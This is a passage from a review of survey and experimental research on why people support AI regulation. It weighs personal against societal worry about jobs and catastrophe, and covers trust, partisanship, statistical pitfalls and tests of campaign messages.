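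The question format may be one reason why perceived risk predicted support for bans more strongly than support for slowing AI. All four risk questions asked people how far they agreed with a statement about AI's dangers, and the questions on bans asked how far they agreed with a ban. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. This habit would have less effect on the score for slowing AI, which included a statement opposing regulation that the researchers scored in reverse. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the cause and the outcome in a single survey can bias results, and that they can't test causation with their data.

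Their four risk statements included something rare, a personal and a national question with the same wording.

| Statement | Average agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 |

The gap between the personal and societal figures was about half a point. The extinction figure isn't comparable with the others because "likely" is a stronger word than "may".

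But Bullock and colleagues averaged the four answers into one score, so their results can't show which worry matters. They had a statistical reason. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions go together, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. The usual formula links alpha to the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

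An alpha of 0.88 across four questions implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between them. People who feared for themselves mostly feared for the country too. The average of the four answers is therefore a good measure of general worry about AI, but it can't separate worry about oneself from worry about the country.

A high alpha doesn't always mean that the questions are interchangeable, because alpha also rises with the number of questions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), another American survey, combined eight concerns about AI into one scale, including the concern that AI threatens the respondent's job. Its alpha was 0.87, nearly the same as Bullock and colleagues', but with eight questions that implies an average correlation between questions of only about 0.46. An analysis that separated the job question from the other seven would have a much better chance of finding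 separate effects.

### Why a regression struggles to separate the two worries

When two worries go together, even a regression that includes both can mislead. Suppose a survey finds these correlations, which are invented but similar in size to those of Bullock and colleagues:

- support for regulation and societal worry: r₁ = 0.60
- support for regulation and personal worry: r₂ = 0.50
- societal worry and personal worry: r₁₂ = 0.75

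Each worry predicts support well by itself. The regression coefficient for societal worry, with personal worry held fixed, is:

b₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.60 − 0.50 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.51

Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives a coefficient of 0.11 for personal worry. The coefficient for societal worry is nearly five times as large, although the raw correlations differ only slightly. A researcher would probably report that societal worry drives support and that personal worry hardly matters.

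The formula subtracts from each worry's correlation the part it shares with the other worry. Because the two overlap so much, little is left, and the result depends on the people whose two worries differ. Just over half of the participants in the Clearer Thinking study were equally worried about both, so they would add little to the comparison.

Random error in the answers adds to the problem. A question's reliability is the share of the variance in its answers that reflects real differences between people. If personal worry has a reliability of 0.8, its observed correlations with the other two variables are too low, and dividing each by the square root of 0.8 corrects them. The correlation with support rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the correlation with societal worry from 0.75 to 0.84. Putting these into the formula gives the second row of the table. The other rows are based on different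 assumptions about the same survey.

| Assumption | Coefficient for societal worry | Coefficient for personal worry |
|---|---|---|
| Both worries measured perfectly | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Personal worry has a reliability of 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Personal worry has a reliability of 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Both worries have a reliability of 0.8 | 1.21 | −0.58 |

With a reliability of 0.7, the two worries matter about equally. People's two answers to Annenberg have a correlation of 0.64, which suggests that 0.7 isn't unusually low for a single survey question. In the last row, personal worry appears to reduce support for regulation, which is hard to believe. The corrected correlation between the two worries there is 0.94, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies small errors.

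The uncertainty comes from not knowing how well the questions measure each worry, so a bigger sample wouldn't solve it. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the coefficients in the first row is only about 0.08 either way. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by asking several questions about each worry, with matching wording, and estimating the reliability of each set.

Answers about oneself may also contain more random error, because people are less certain how AI will affect them than how it will affect everyone. Ordinary regressions would then tend to understate the effect of personal concern, as they apparently did in the Swedish study of voting.

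Bullock and colleagues' data are public, so anyone could rerun the regression with the personal and national statements entered separately. The result would be only suggestive, because there is just one statement for each worry, but it would test Sjöberg's finding that, for hazards people can't control, worry about oneself is the better predictor of demand for protection.

### Trust

Support for regulation may depend less on worry than on whom people trust to deal with the problem. In Bullock and colleagues' full model, trust in AI technologies such as chatbots was associated with less support for slowing AI (a coefficient of −0.18) and for bans (−0.16). Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for slowing AI (−0.14) but not clearly with support for bans. In the model without perceived risk, trust in companies also predicted less support for bans, which suggests that this trust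 reduces support partly by making AI seem less dangerous.

The link between trust in government and support for slowing AI depends on which other variables are held constant. On its own, greater trust in governments went with less support (a correlation of −0.28). In a regression that held constant trust in AI companies, trust in AI and perceived risk, it went with slightly more support (+0.08). The sign reversed because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI itself (0.62), and these kinds of trust go with less support.

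The coefficient for slowing AI doubled to +0.16 when the measure of trust also included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. So some support seems to rest on the belief that regulation can work. Americans' low confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI may be keeping support lower than worry alone would produce. A visible failure by regulators could also reduce support even if people's worries stayed the same.

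Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for AI regulation and trust in either government or technology companies. They asked if AI requires regulation at all, and people can agree that it does whether they expect the government or the companies to do it. In their conjoint experiment, where respondents had to choose, those who trusted government more had a stronger preference for government rules over self-regulation.

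*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a diagram estimated from survey answers in which links show which answers remain related after accounting for the others. Whether respondents thought the European Union's regulation of AI was appropriate was consistently among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. Ideology was connected to support largely through this judgment. Interest in AI affected whether people knew about EU rules but did not directly affect whether they supported regulation. The judgment about EU regulation is a less informative predictor than it seems, because thinking the current rules are too weak is almost the same as wanting stronger ones. It also doesn't explain why some people find the rules too weak, and worry about oneself or about society could be the reason.

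### Politics

Ideology predicted support in some surveys and not in others. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of ideology. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans when the regression included only personal traits (0.11), but the difference shrank to 0.04 and became insignificant when the regression also included perceived risk. In a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series (*BSA 42*), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is not politically neutral, because it raises concerns about power, equity and governance. The early research that NatCen cites found ideology more important than self-interest.

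Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure politics. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on a left–right scale using three economic questions, about income equality, public ownership and who should provide for people in need. The answers may be a poor guide to which party someone votes for, and in the United States party matters a good deal, as Annenberg's summer survey showed.

Support also depends on how specific the question is. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on the American politics of AI, broad and abstract questions about regulation find support in both parties, but more specific questions reveal a pronounced partisan gap. One reason could be that people have no firm opinion about the details and follow politicians they trust, which political scientists call taking a party cue. Agreement on guardrails in surveys may therefore overstate how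 many people in both parties would back a particular law.

Party cues also make the effect of worry harder to measure. A Democrat who hears Bernie Sanders attack the AI industry may come to see AI as more dangerous and also to want it regulated, without the first opinion causing the second. Controlling for party removes the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, but not the difference between Democrats who follow Sanders closely and those who don't. Societal worry is probably more prone to this problem than personal worry, as views of the national economy were in Sweden, because politicians mostly talk about the country.

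### Using AI

YouGov found that 75% of American workers who said they used AI very often wanted the government to regulate its use in the workplace, compared with 46% of those who never used it. This suggests that familiarity with AI does not reassure people. Among all Americans, 50% supported such regulation and 24% opposed it.

Frequent users might want rules because they understand what AI can do to their jobs, which would be a form of personal concern. They might also be more likely to have an opinion. About a quarter of Americans took neither side, and if most of them rarely use AI, that would lower the share of non-users in favour even if non-users were no more likely to oppose regulation. Comparing the share of each group that opposes regulation would help to distinguish these explanations.

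In Bullock and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people who reported using AI systems and seeing news about them more often were less supportive of slowing AI (−0.16) when the regression included only personal traits. The link disappeared when the regression also included trust in government, companies and AI. Frequent users tended to trust AI more, which seems to account for their lower support. The two findings are compatible because YouGov asked about regulating AI at work, while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing its development. For example, a paralegal who relies on AI for research may well want limits on how her firm uses it to monitor her without wanting to delay the next model.

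### Which came first

All these estimates assume that worry comes before support, so Fordham and Kleinberg's objection applies to them. Question order can add to the problem. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents said whether AI was a risk to society, then how predictable its consequences were, and then whether it required regulation. Some who had just described AI as a risk may have agreed that it required regulation to be consistent.

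Interviewing the same people more than once would help, as it did in the study of votes. If worry comes first, people who have become more worried about the country since the first interview should want more regulation in the second, even after accounting for what they wanted before. Annenberg asked both questions in repeated interviews, but answers changed so little from one interview to the next that a test with these data could easily miss a real effect.

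## Experiments that tell people AI threatens their own job or other people's

Interviews can't easily show whether worry comes before support for regulation, but researchers can create some of the worry themselves in randomised experiments. Most of these experiments have changed opinions about policy only slightly. They are also hard to interpret, because a warning about jobs can raise worry about oneself and about the country at once, and several researchers asked about benefits or retraining rather than rules for AI.

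### News about one's own kind of work

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, came closest to testing whose job people have in mind. Some respondents read about how technology will affect people who do routine, repetitive work. Others read about how it will affect white-collar workers, whose tasks are mostly mental. A placebo group read about neither.

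Comparing these groups is one way to separate the two concerns. If office workers who read about the threat to warehouse staff want more regulation than similar office workers in the placebo group, worry about their own jobs isn't the obvious reason. If office workers who read about the threat to office work want even more regulation, the extra support suggests self-interest. Heinrich and Witko predicted both effects.

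Heinrich and Witko found only modest effects on average. But people who knew more about technology reacted strongly to the information about AI, and in the way the two had predicted. Perhaps a bookkeeper has to know what a chatbot can do with accounts before news about AI and office work alarms her. But this knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, and people who have it are probably better educated and more likely to have white-collar jobs, either of which could explain their reaction.

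Extra support among people who read about their own kind of work would also not come purely from worry about themselves. News about office work concerns millions of people, so an office worker who reads it may worry about her colleagues (group concern) as well as herself.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that made the personal threat more specific. Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for redistributing income. Research on other policies suggests that self-interest matters when the stakes are clear, as they are when people see a machine do their own work. But the effect may not come only from self-interest, because a translator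 who watches a chatbot translate a contract also learns something about what AI could do to paralegals.

Written information about one's own job may be too weak to change opinions about policy. In a series of studies by Baobao Zhang, cited in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024), some people received general information about the risk of automation and others received information about their own jobs. Both kinds changed factual beliefs about automation, but neither changed policy opinions.

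### Warnings about jobs in general

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 to learn how people react to the way politicians might talk about AI. About 70%, chosen at random, read a statement by a fictional politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The balanced version combined the two.

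The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted intervention. They also offered respondents three Change.org petitions, one for each point of view, and 45% of the same group said they were willing to sign one. The table shows how each statement changed these answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
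|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on demand for intervention. The effect was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and a statistically insignificant 2.7 in Germany.

At the end of the survey, respondents estimated the chance that automation or AI would cost them their own job within five years. Their answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to the threat to society, which is reasonable because demand for intervention rose without a significant rise in perceived personal risk. But this conclusion depends on ruling out personal worry. The researchers asked about national job prospects before anyone read a statement, so they didn't directly measure whether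 the pessimistic statement made people more worried about the country. Some respondents may have just agreed with a politician who sounded sensible and promised to protect workers.

A general wish for intervention also didn't lead people to demand particular rules. Respondents could choose any number of nine policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on technology companies, a category that combined regulating AI and social media more strongly with breaking up large firms. If worry about jobs had caused this, the optimistic statement should have lowered support. Perhaps reading anything about AI made regulation seem more relevant.

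The petitions were meant to measure behaviour as well as opinion. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only around 3% did so on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the petition effects in the table cover only what people said they would do. The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it did not significantly increase the share who said they would sign a petition.

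People over 65 were an exception. Among them, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Most people that age have retired, so fear for their own jobs is unlikely to explain the increase. They may have been thinking of their children or the country. However, the researchers examined many subgroups, and some large differences will appear by chance.

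Battiston and colleagues also tested whether the effects depended on how much people knew about AI. Only 24% of the group that read no statement knew that language models work by prediction. The effects did not differ significantly with knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with Heinrich and Witko's finding. One possible reason is that people without technical knowledge can easily follow a politician's forecast about jobs but can't as easily work out what AI will do to a particular kind of work.

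About two months later, the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the respondents again. The differences in demand for intervention had disappeared (p = 0.80). Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government in the meantime may have made people forget the short text about AI.

Making the threat seem closer in time has been no more effective at raising support for policy responses. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, money for retraining or limits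 on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that the forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change opinions about policy.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss when the researchers examined each date separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more credible. Many of those who became more worried were very unlikely to be thinking about their own careers, since a worker aged 40 in 2024 would be 76 by 2060. They may have been worrying about younger people or responding to the word "jobs".

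### What people think after using AI

Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage.

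Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were no more likely, on average, to expect to lose their jobs, but they were more in favour of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left politically. Their support for unemployment benefits and for a government guarantee of jobs also rose, though these increases were of borderline statistical significance. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that "sociotropic preferences dominate self-interest". In their account, people who use AI feel safe themselves but realise that others may lose out, and want the government to help those others.

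This explanation is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers preregistered the prediction that using AI would make people fear for their own jobs and so want more protection. They added the sociotropic explanation after this fear failed to appear. They did not ask how worried people were about other workers, and the answers to the most closely related questions suggest the opposite. People who had used ChatGPT were more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity.

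Personal worry also changed in ways the average doesn't show. Haslberger and colleagues asked respondents whether they expected to lose their job because they were not good enough with new technology or because someone better with it would replace them. The table shows the share who thought this likely and the effect of using ChatGPT on support for social policy, measured on five-point scales.

| Group | Fears losing job, without ChatGPT | Fears losing job, after using ChatGPT | Effect on support for social policy |
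|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% | Benefits −0.3 points, training unchanged |
| Men | 8% | 10% | Benefits +0.3 points, training +0.3 points |
| People with a degree | 11% | 8% | Clear increase for training only |
| People without a degree | 6% | 14% | Generally larger increases than among people with a degree |

Men became slightly more worried and more supportive of social policy, while women became less worried and no more supportive. People without a degree became more worried and increased their support for social policy more than graduates did. Self-interest would produce this pattern. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because women and men moved to the left by the same amount, and using ChatGPT did not make any of these groups more afraid of losing their jobs to the technology itself. The subgroups are also small, but the differences between them still weaken the claim that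 self-interest had little to do with the result.

The result also doesn't extend to AI regulation. The only question about regulation was whether the government should limit the use of some forms of AI. Using ChatGPT reduced support for such limits by 7 to 10 points, while making people more inclined to help workers adapt. It also made them more optimistic about what AI would do for "people like me" and about its benefits overall, so the experiment can't show which of these changes reduced support for limits.

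### Reassurance and shared benefits

If worry causes support for policy, reducing the worry should reduce the support. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tested this in *The End of Work Feels Near*. Their experiment, run in early 2019, well before ChatGPT, included 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. One randomly chosen group read that new digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, because they can make firms more competitive. The researchers cited a study of robots in 17 countries as evidence.

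The information reduced worry about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations but didn't significantly change people's worry about losing their own jobs. Arntz and colleagues therefore unintentionally changed societal concern while leaving personal concern roughly unchanged, as a test of societal concern requires.

Unfortunately for the question of regulation, they asked about redistribution, help for the poor, unemployment support and retraining. They found no average effect on demand for these policies. The effect depended on what people had thought beforehand about the value of human work:

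- Optimists, who had expected technology to increase the value of human work, wanted less government help after reading the information.
- People who had expected little change wanted somewhat more.
- Pessimists, who had expected the value of human work to fall, did not change their views on policy, even though they became less worried about unemployment.

Arntz and colleagues speculate that reassurance had two opposing effects. Less worried people need less help from the government, but reassurance may also make policy seem worthwhile to people who had thought the problem was too big for any policy to solve. The second effect resembles the finding by Bullock and colleagues that support for slowing AI is higher among people who believe governments are able to regulate it. If this second effect is strong, frightening people about AI could sometimes reduce their support for rules.

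In *Luddite or technophile?*, Lee (2024) reports an online survey experiment in Britain and Sweden. People supported faster technological change when they saw its benefits as widely shared, but this shift occurred mainly among those whose jobs were relatively safe from automation. People whose jobs are at risk may not be reassured by the idea that society will share the gains.

Lee also found that worried people were more likely to want restrictions on automation and compensation for lost jobs. So were people in occupations at risk from automation who thought workers were poorly protected. These patterns were stronger in Britain, where workers have weaker protection than in Sweden. People weren't randomly assigned to occupations, so the comparison could reflect other differences between workers. But it suggests that personal concern leads to support for restrictions partly because people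 expect to bear the loss alone. If so, good unemployment insurance might weaken support for AI regulation among people who fear for their jobs.

### Regulation and welfare are different outcomes

People who worry about AI can favour restricting it, helping the people it harms, or both. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of policy. Investment means education and retraining. Compensation means money for those who lose out, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income. Steering means influencing the speed or direction of technological change, for example by taxing technology companies. Regulation of AI is a form of steering.

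Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, separated compensation from "protectionist" policies, which aim to prevent technological change. Their experiment, which Haslberger and colleagues summarise, gave people in Spain information about the risks of technology. This increased support for slowing the technology but not for compensation. The table uses the same distinction to sort the results of several experiments.

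| Experiment | What people read or did | Support for regulating or slowing technology | Support for welfare or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues | Read about the risks of technology | Rose | Compensation did not rise |
| Arntz and colleagues | Read that technology need not reduce employment | Not measured | No change on average |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT | Fell | Rose, mainly for training |
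| Menon and Zhang | Read forecasts for 2026, 2030 or 2060 | No change | No change |
| Battiston and colleagues | Read a politician's pessimistic statement | Wish for intervention rose, support for constraints on technology companies rose slightly | Rose slightly |

Except for Menon and Zhang's null result, the regulation column is consistent with people wanting more restrictions after hearing that technology is dangerous and fewer after finding it useful. The welfare column doesn't follow this pattern, so experiments on welfare are a poor substitute for experiments on regulation. Haslberger and colleagues' claim about motives applies only to the welfare column.

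### Why the effects are small

A weak average effect doesn't prove that worry has little influence on policy views. In most of these experiments, people read one short text that changed their worry only slightly, so even a strong influence would have been hard to detect.

The numbers from Arntz and colleagues show the difficulty. Their information changed worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. Suppose that worry has the same effect on support for regulation as the association that Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for slowing AI, which was 0.49 standard deviations of support for each standard deviation of risk. Support would then change by:

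0.15 × 0.49 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, in standard deviations, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

This gives about 700 people per group for the effect on worry, which is the minimum that Arntz and colleagues cite, and about 2,900 for the effect on support. Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each of their four groups. Their null results are useful evidence against large effects, but their experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

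Inattention also weakens the treatment. Battiston and colleagues made respondents answer questions about the statement before continuing, and let them reread it if they got something wrong. When they kept only the 8,846 people who had made fewer than three mistakes, the estimated effects roughly doubled. Those people may differ from the rest in other ways, but many of those excluded had probably barely read the text.

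The dates of the experiments also matter. Arntz and colleagues collected their data in 2019, Haslberger and colleagues in 2023, and the other two teams in 2024. Since then, more American workers have begun to fear for their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker now sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A new experiment could find larger effects if people now take the warning seriously, or smaller ones if they have already heard it many times.

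People draw conclusions about the economy from news about their own jobs, and vice versa. An experiment that changes both worries at once cannot show which one changed people's views of regulation. Larger samples and newer data would not solve this problem, which Dafoe and colleagues describe.

### An experiment that would separate the two worries

Researchers could solve much of this problem by varying the two risks independently. They would give every respondent one forecast for the respondent's own occupation and one for national employment, and randomly assign each forecast to be alarming or reassuring, which produces four groups. One bookkeeper might read that AI will probably replace most bookkeepers but that new jobs will keep national employment steady. Another might read that demand for bookkeepers will hold up while unemployment rises elsewhere. Experts disagree enough about AI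 that researchers could probably use real forecasts for many occupations without deceiving anyone.

Suppose the four groups then gave these invented answers, where each figure is the share who want stricter rules on AI:

| | Low risk to the country | High risk to the country |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk to own job** | 50% | 58% |
| **High risk to own job** | 54% | 70% |

A high risk to one's own job adds 4 points to support when the country seems safe and 12 when it doesn't, or 8 on average. A high risk to the country adds 8 points when one's own job seems safe and 16 when it doesn't, or 12 on average. An ordinary experiment that compared a control group with people given a single warning that raised both worries would produce a difference of about 20 points, from 50% to 70%, and researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from each worry.

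In this example, each worry also strengthens the other's effect. Something similar may happen in practice, since Lee's results suggest that people's own risk changes how they respond to news about society, and Huddy and colleagues found that worry about terrorism had more effect on people who felt personally insecure. Detecting such an interaction takes a large sample. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 3 points for each average effect but about 6 for the interaction. Battiston and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the United States alone.

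Stating both risks does not guarantee that respondents believe both statements. The bookkeeper who reads that her occupation is doomed may still doubt that other jobs are safe. Researchers should therefore ask about both worries afterwards. If each forecast affects both worries, they can still separate the effects, provided that the forecasts influence support only through these worries and that the two effects simply add up. Let b₁ be the effect of personal worry on support and b₂ the effect of societal worry, and suppose, again in invented figures and standard deviations, that:

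- the alarming forecast about one's own job raises personal worry by 0.3, societal worry by 0.1 and support by 0.06;
- the alarming forecast about the country raises personal worry by 0.1, societal worry by 0.3 and support by 0.10.

This gives two equations:

0.3 × b₁ + 0.1 × b₂ = 0.06

0.1 × b₁ + 0.3 × b₂ = 0.10

The solution is b₁ = 0.1 and b₂ = 0.3, so societal worry would have three times the effect of personal worry. A study with only one forecast gives one equation for two unknowns, so it can't estimate both effects, however large its sample.

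The method works only if the forecasts affect the two worries differently, and there is evidence that they can. In Arntz and colleagues' data, the correlation between worry about national unemployment and worry about one's own job was below 0.1, compared with about 0.65 among Bullock and colleagues' more general questions about harm. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that in Denmark and especially India, people who actively used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own jobs (by 0.28 standard deviations) but a smaller threat to society (by 0.17).

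Nobody appears to have published an experiment on support for AI regulation that separately varies the threat to people's own jobs and the threat to the country. Heinrich and Witko came close, but whether the news concerned a respondent's own kind of work depended on the respondent's occupation as well as on chance, and they did not separately vary the outlook for the country. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment that varies only the personal threat, by correcting people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs. Heinrich, Archer and Witko, in *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, use news about well-known local firms in Britain and the United States. They expect that layoffs will shape people's feelings about AI whether the firm is booming or failing, and that those feelings will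 shape opinions on policy. For most people reading the news, both the firm's fortunes and its layoffs concern others.

Another approach, used in welfare research, is to vary who benefits from a policy. In a 2022 survey, Prosser and colleagues asked people about a 10% rise in the basic state pension for households with incomes below a limit, randomly set at £14,999, £29,999 or £49,999. A household with an income of £20,000 would qualify under the two higher limits but not the lowest. People who qualified were more supportive, and the difference shrank as the limit rose and more people qualified.

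A version for AI could describe a ban on replacing workers with AI and randomly vary whether it covers the respondent's occupation. If people supported the ban almost as much when it protected only others, self-interest could not be the main reason for their support. This approach suits rules that protect particular jobs, but it wouldn't work for safety testing of powerful systems, which protects everyone or no one. The design with two forecasts has a similar limit, because no researcher can credibly tell people that humanity will die out but they will be fine.

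## Experiments with warnings of catastrophe

Extinction would kill the reader along with everyone else, so a warning about it can't separate worry about oneself from worry about society. Researchers who study such warnings have therefore asked other questions, such as whether the warnings make people forget the harms AI already causes, or whether they move people less than messages about jobs or children do. Campaigners ran several of these tests to find out what to say, and few of the tests measured support for particular rules.

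### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics argue that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it distracts the public from present harms, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has this distracting effect in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

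Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years and how large its impact would be.

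The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, so they adjusted the p-values in the last column for this. Values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
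| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was a fall of 0.42 points in May, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

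*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, takes the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. The data don't fully support its title, because catastrophe headlines also raised concern about immediate harms in February, but the effect was smaller and not significant in June. The experiments are better evidence against a large distraction effect than for the claim that one worry increases another. They also tested individual readers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that funders and regulators could still neglect present harms even if the public doesn't.

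Participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about as high as the impact of immediate harms. They may not have been picturing the end of humanity, or the scale may have hidden the difference, since someone who gives misinformation a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. Sjöberg found that demand for protection mostly follows the severity of the outcome, so if people don't see extinction as worse than misinformation, warnings about it lose their main advantage.

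Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, and in May they added questions about support for AI governance. But the article's main text gives no results for these, so its findings are about worry, not support for regulation. If the capability ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the rough calculation used above for Arntz and colleagues' experiment gives a rise in support of about 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.49). Detecting that takes about 830 people per group, and the May experiment was nearly large enough, with about 750. The data are public, so anyone could check whether support rose.

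The outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi list don't include worry about oneself. Their experiments therefore compare societal concerns with each other.

### The case for concrete messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They believe the extinction risk is real and want the public to press for rules that would reduce it, but they give three psychological reasons why warnings about it fail.

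- People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend the worldview they already have and dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the length of the tasks AI can complete by itself has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows about 380-fold in five years. Someone who expects the first seven months' gain simply to repeat will predict less than tenfold growth, and a story about a sudden takeover will sound far-fetched.
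- People engage with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence counts against the argument about death. They tested messages on six themes, and the ones about weapons of mass destruction did better than the ones about extinction. Messages about children did better still, even though people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The researchers also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy. They reply that everyone knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That reply relies on personal reference points and implies that people can face a message about mass death if the danger seems real to them.

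People's poor intuition for exponential growth should weaken warnings about jobs too, because the AI that replaces accountants would come from the same rapid progress. Yet job messages scored highest. The argument about reference points fits the results best, but it rests on a finding that people remember information better when they connect it to themselves, which does not show that they are more likely to sign a petition.

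Levels of worry don't explain why one message would do better than another, because the worries are about equally common. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about AI's effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls. They also report that people hardly ever searched the internet for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until reports of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. This shows that shocking news can make people curious about rules, but it is weaker evidence of what a campaign message can do.

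### What the message test measured

For their main test, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each theme. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, children second, and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

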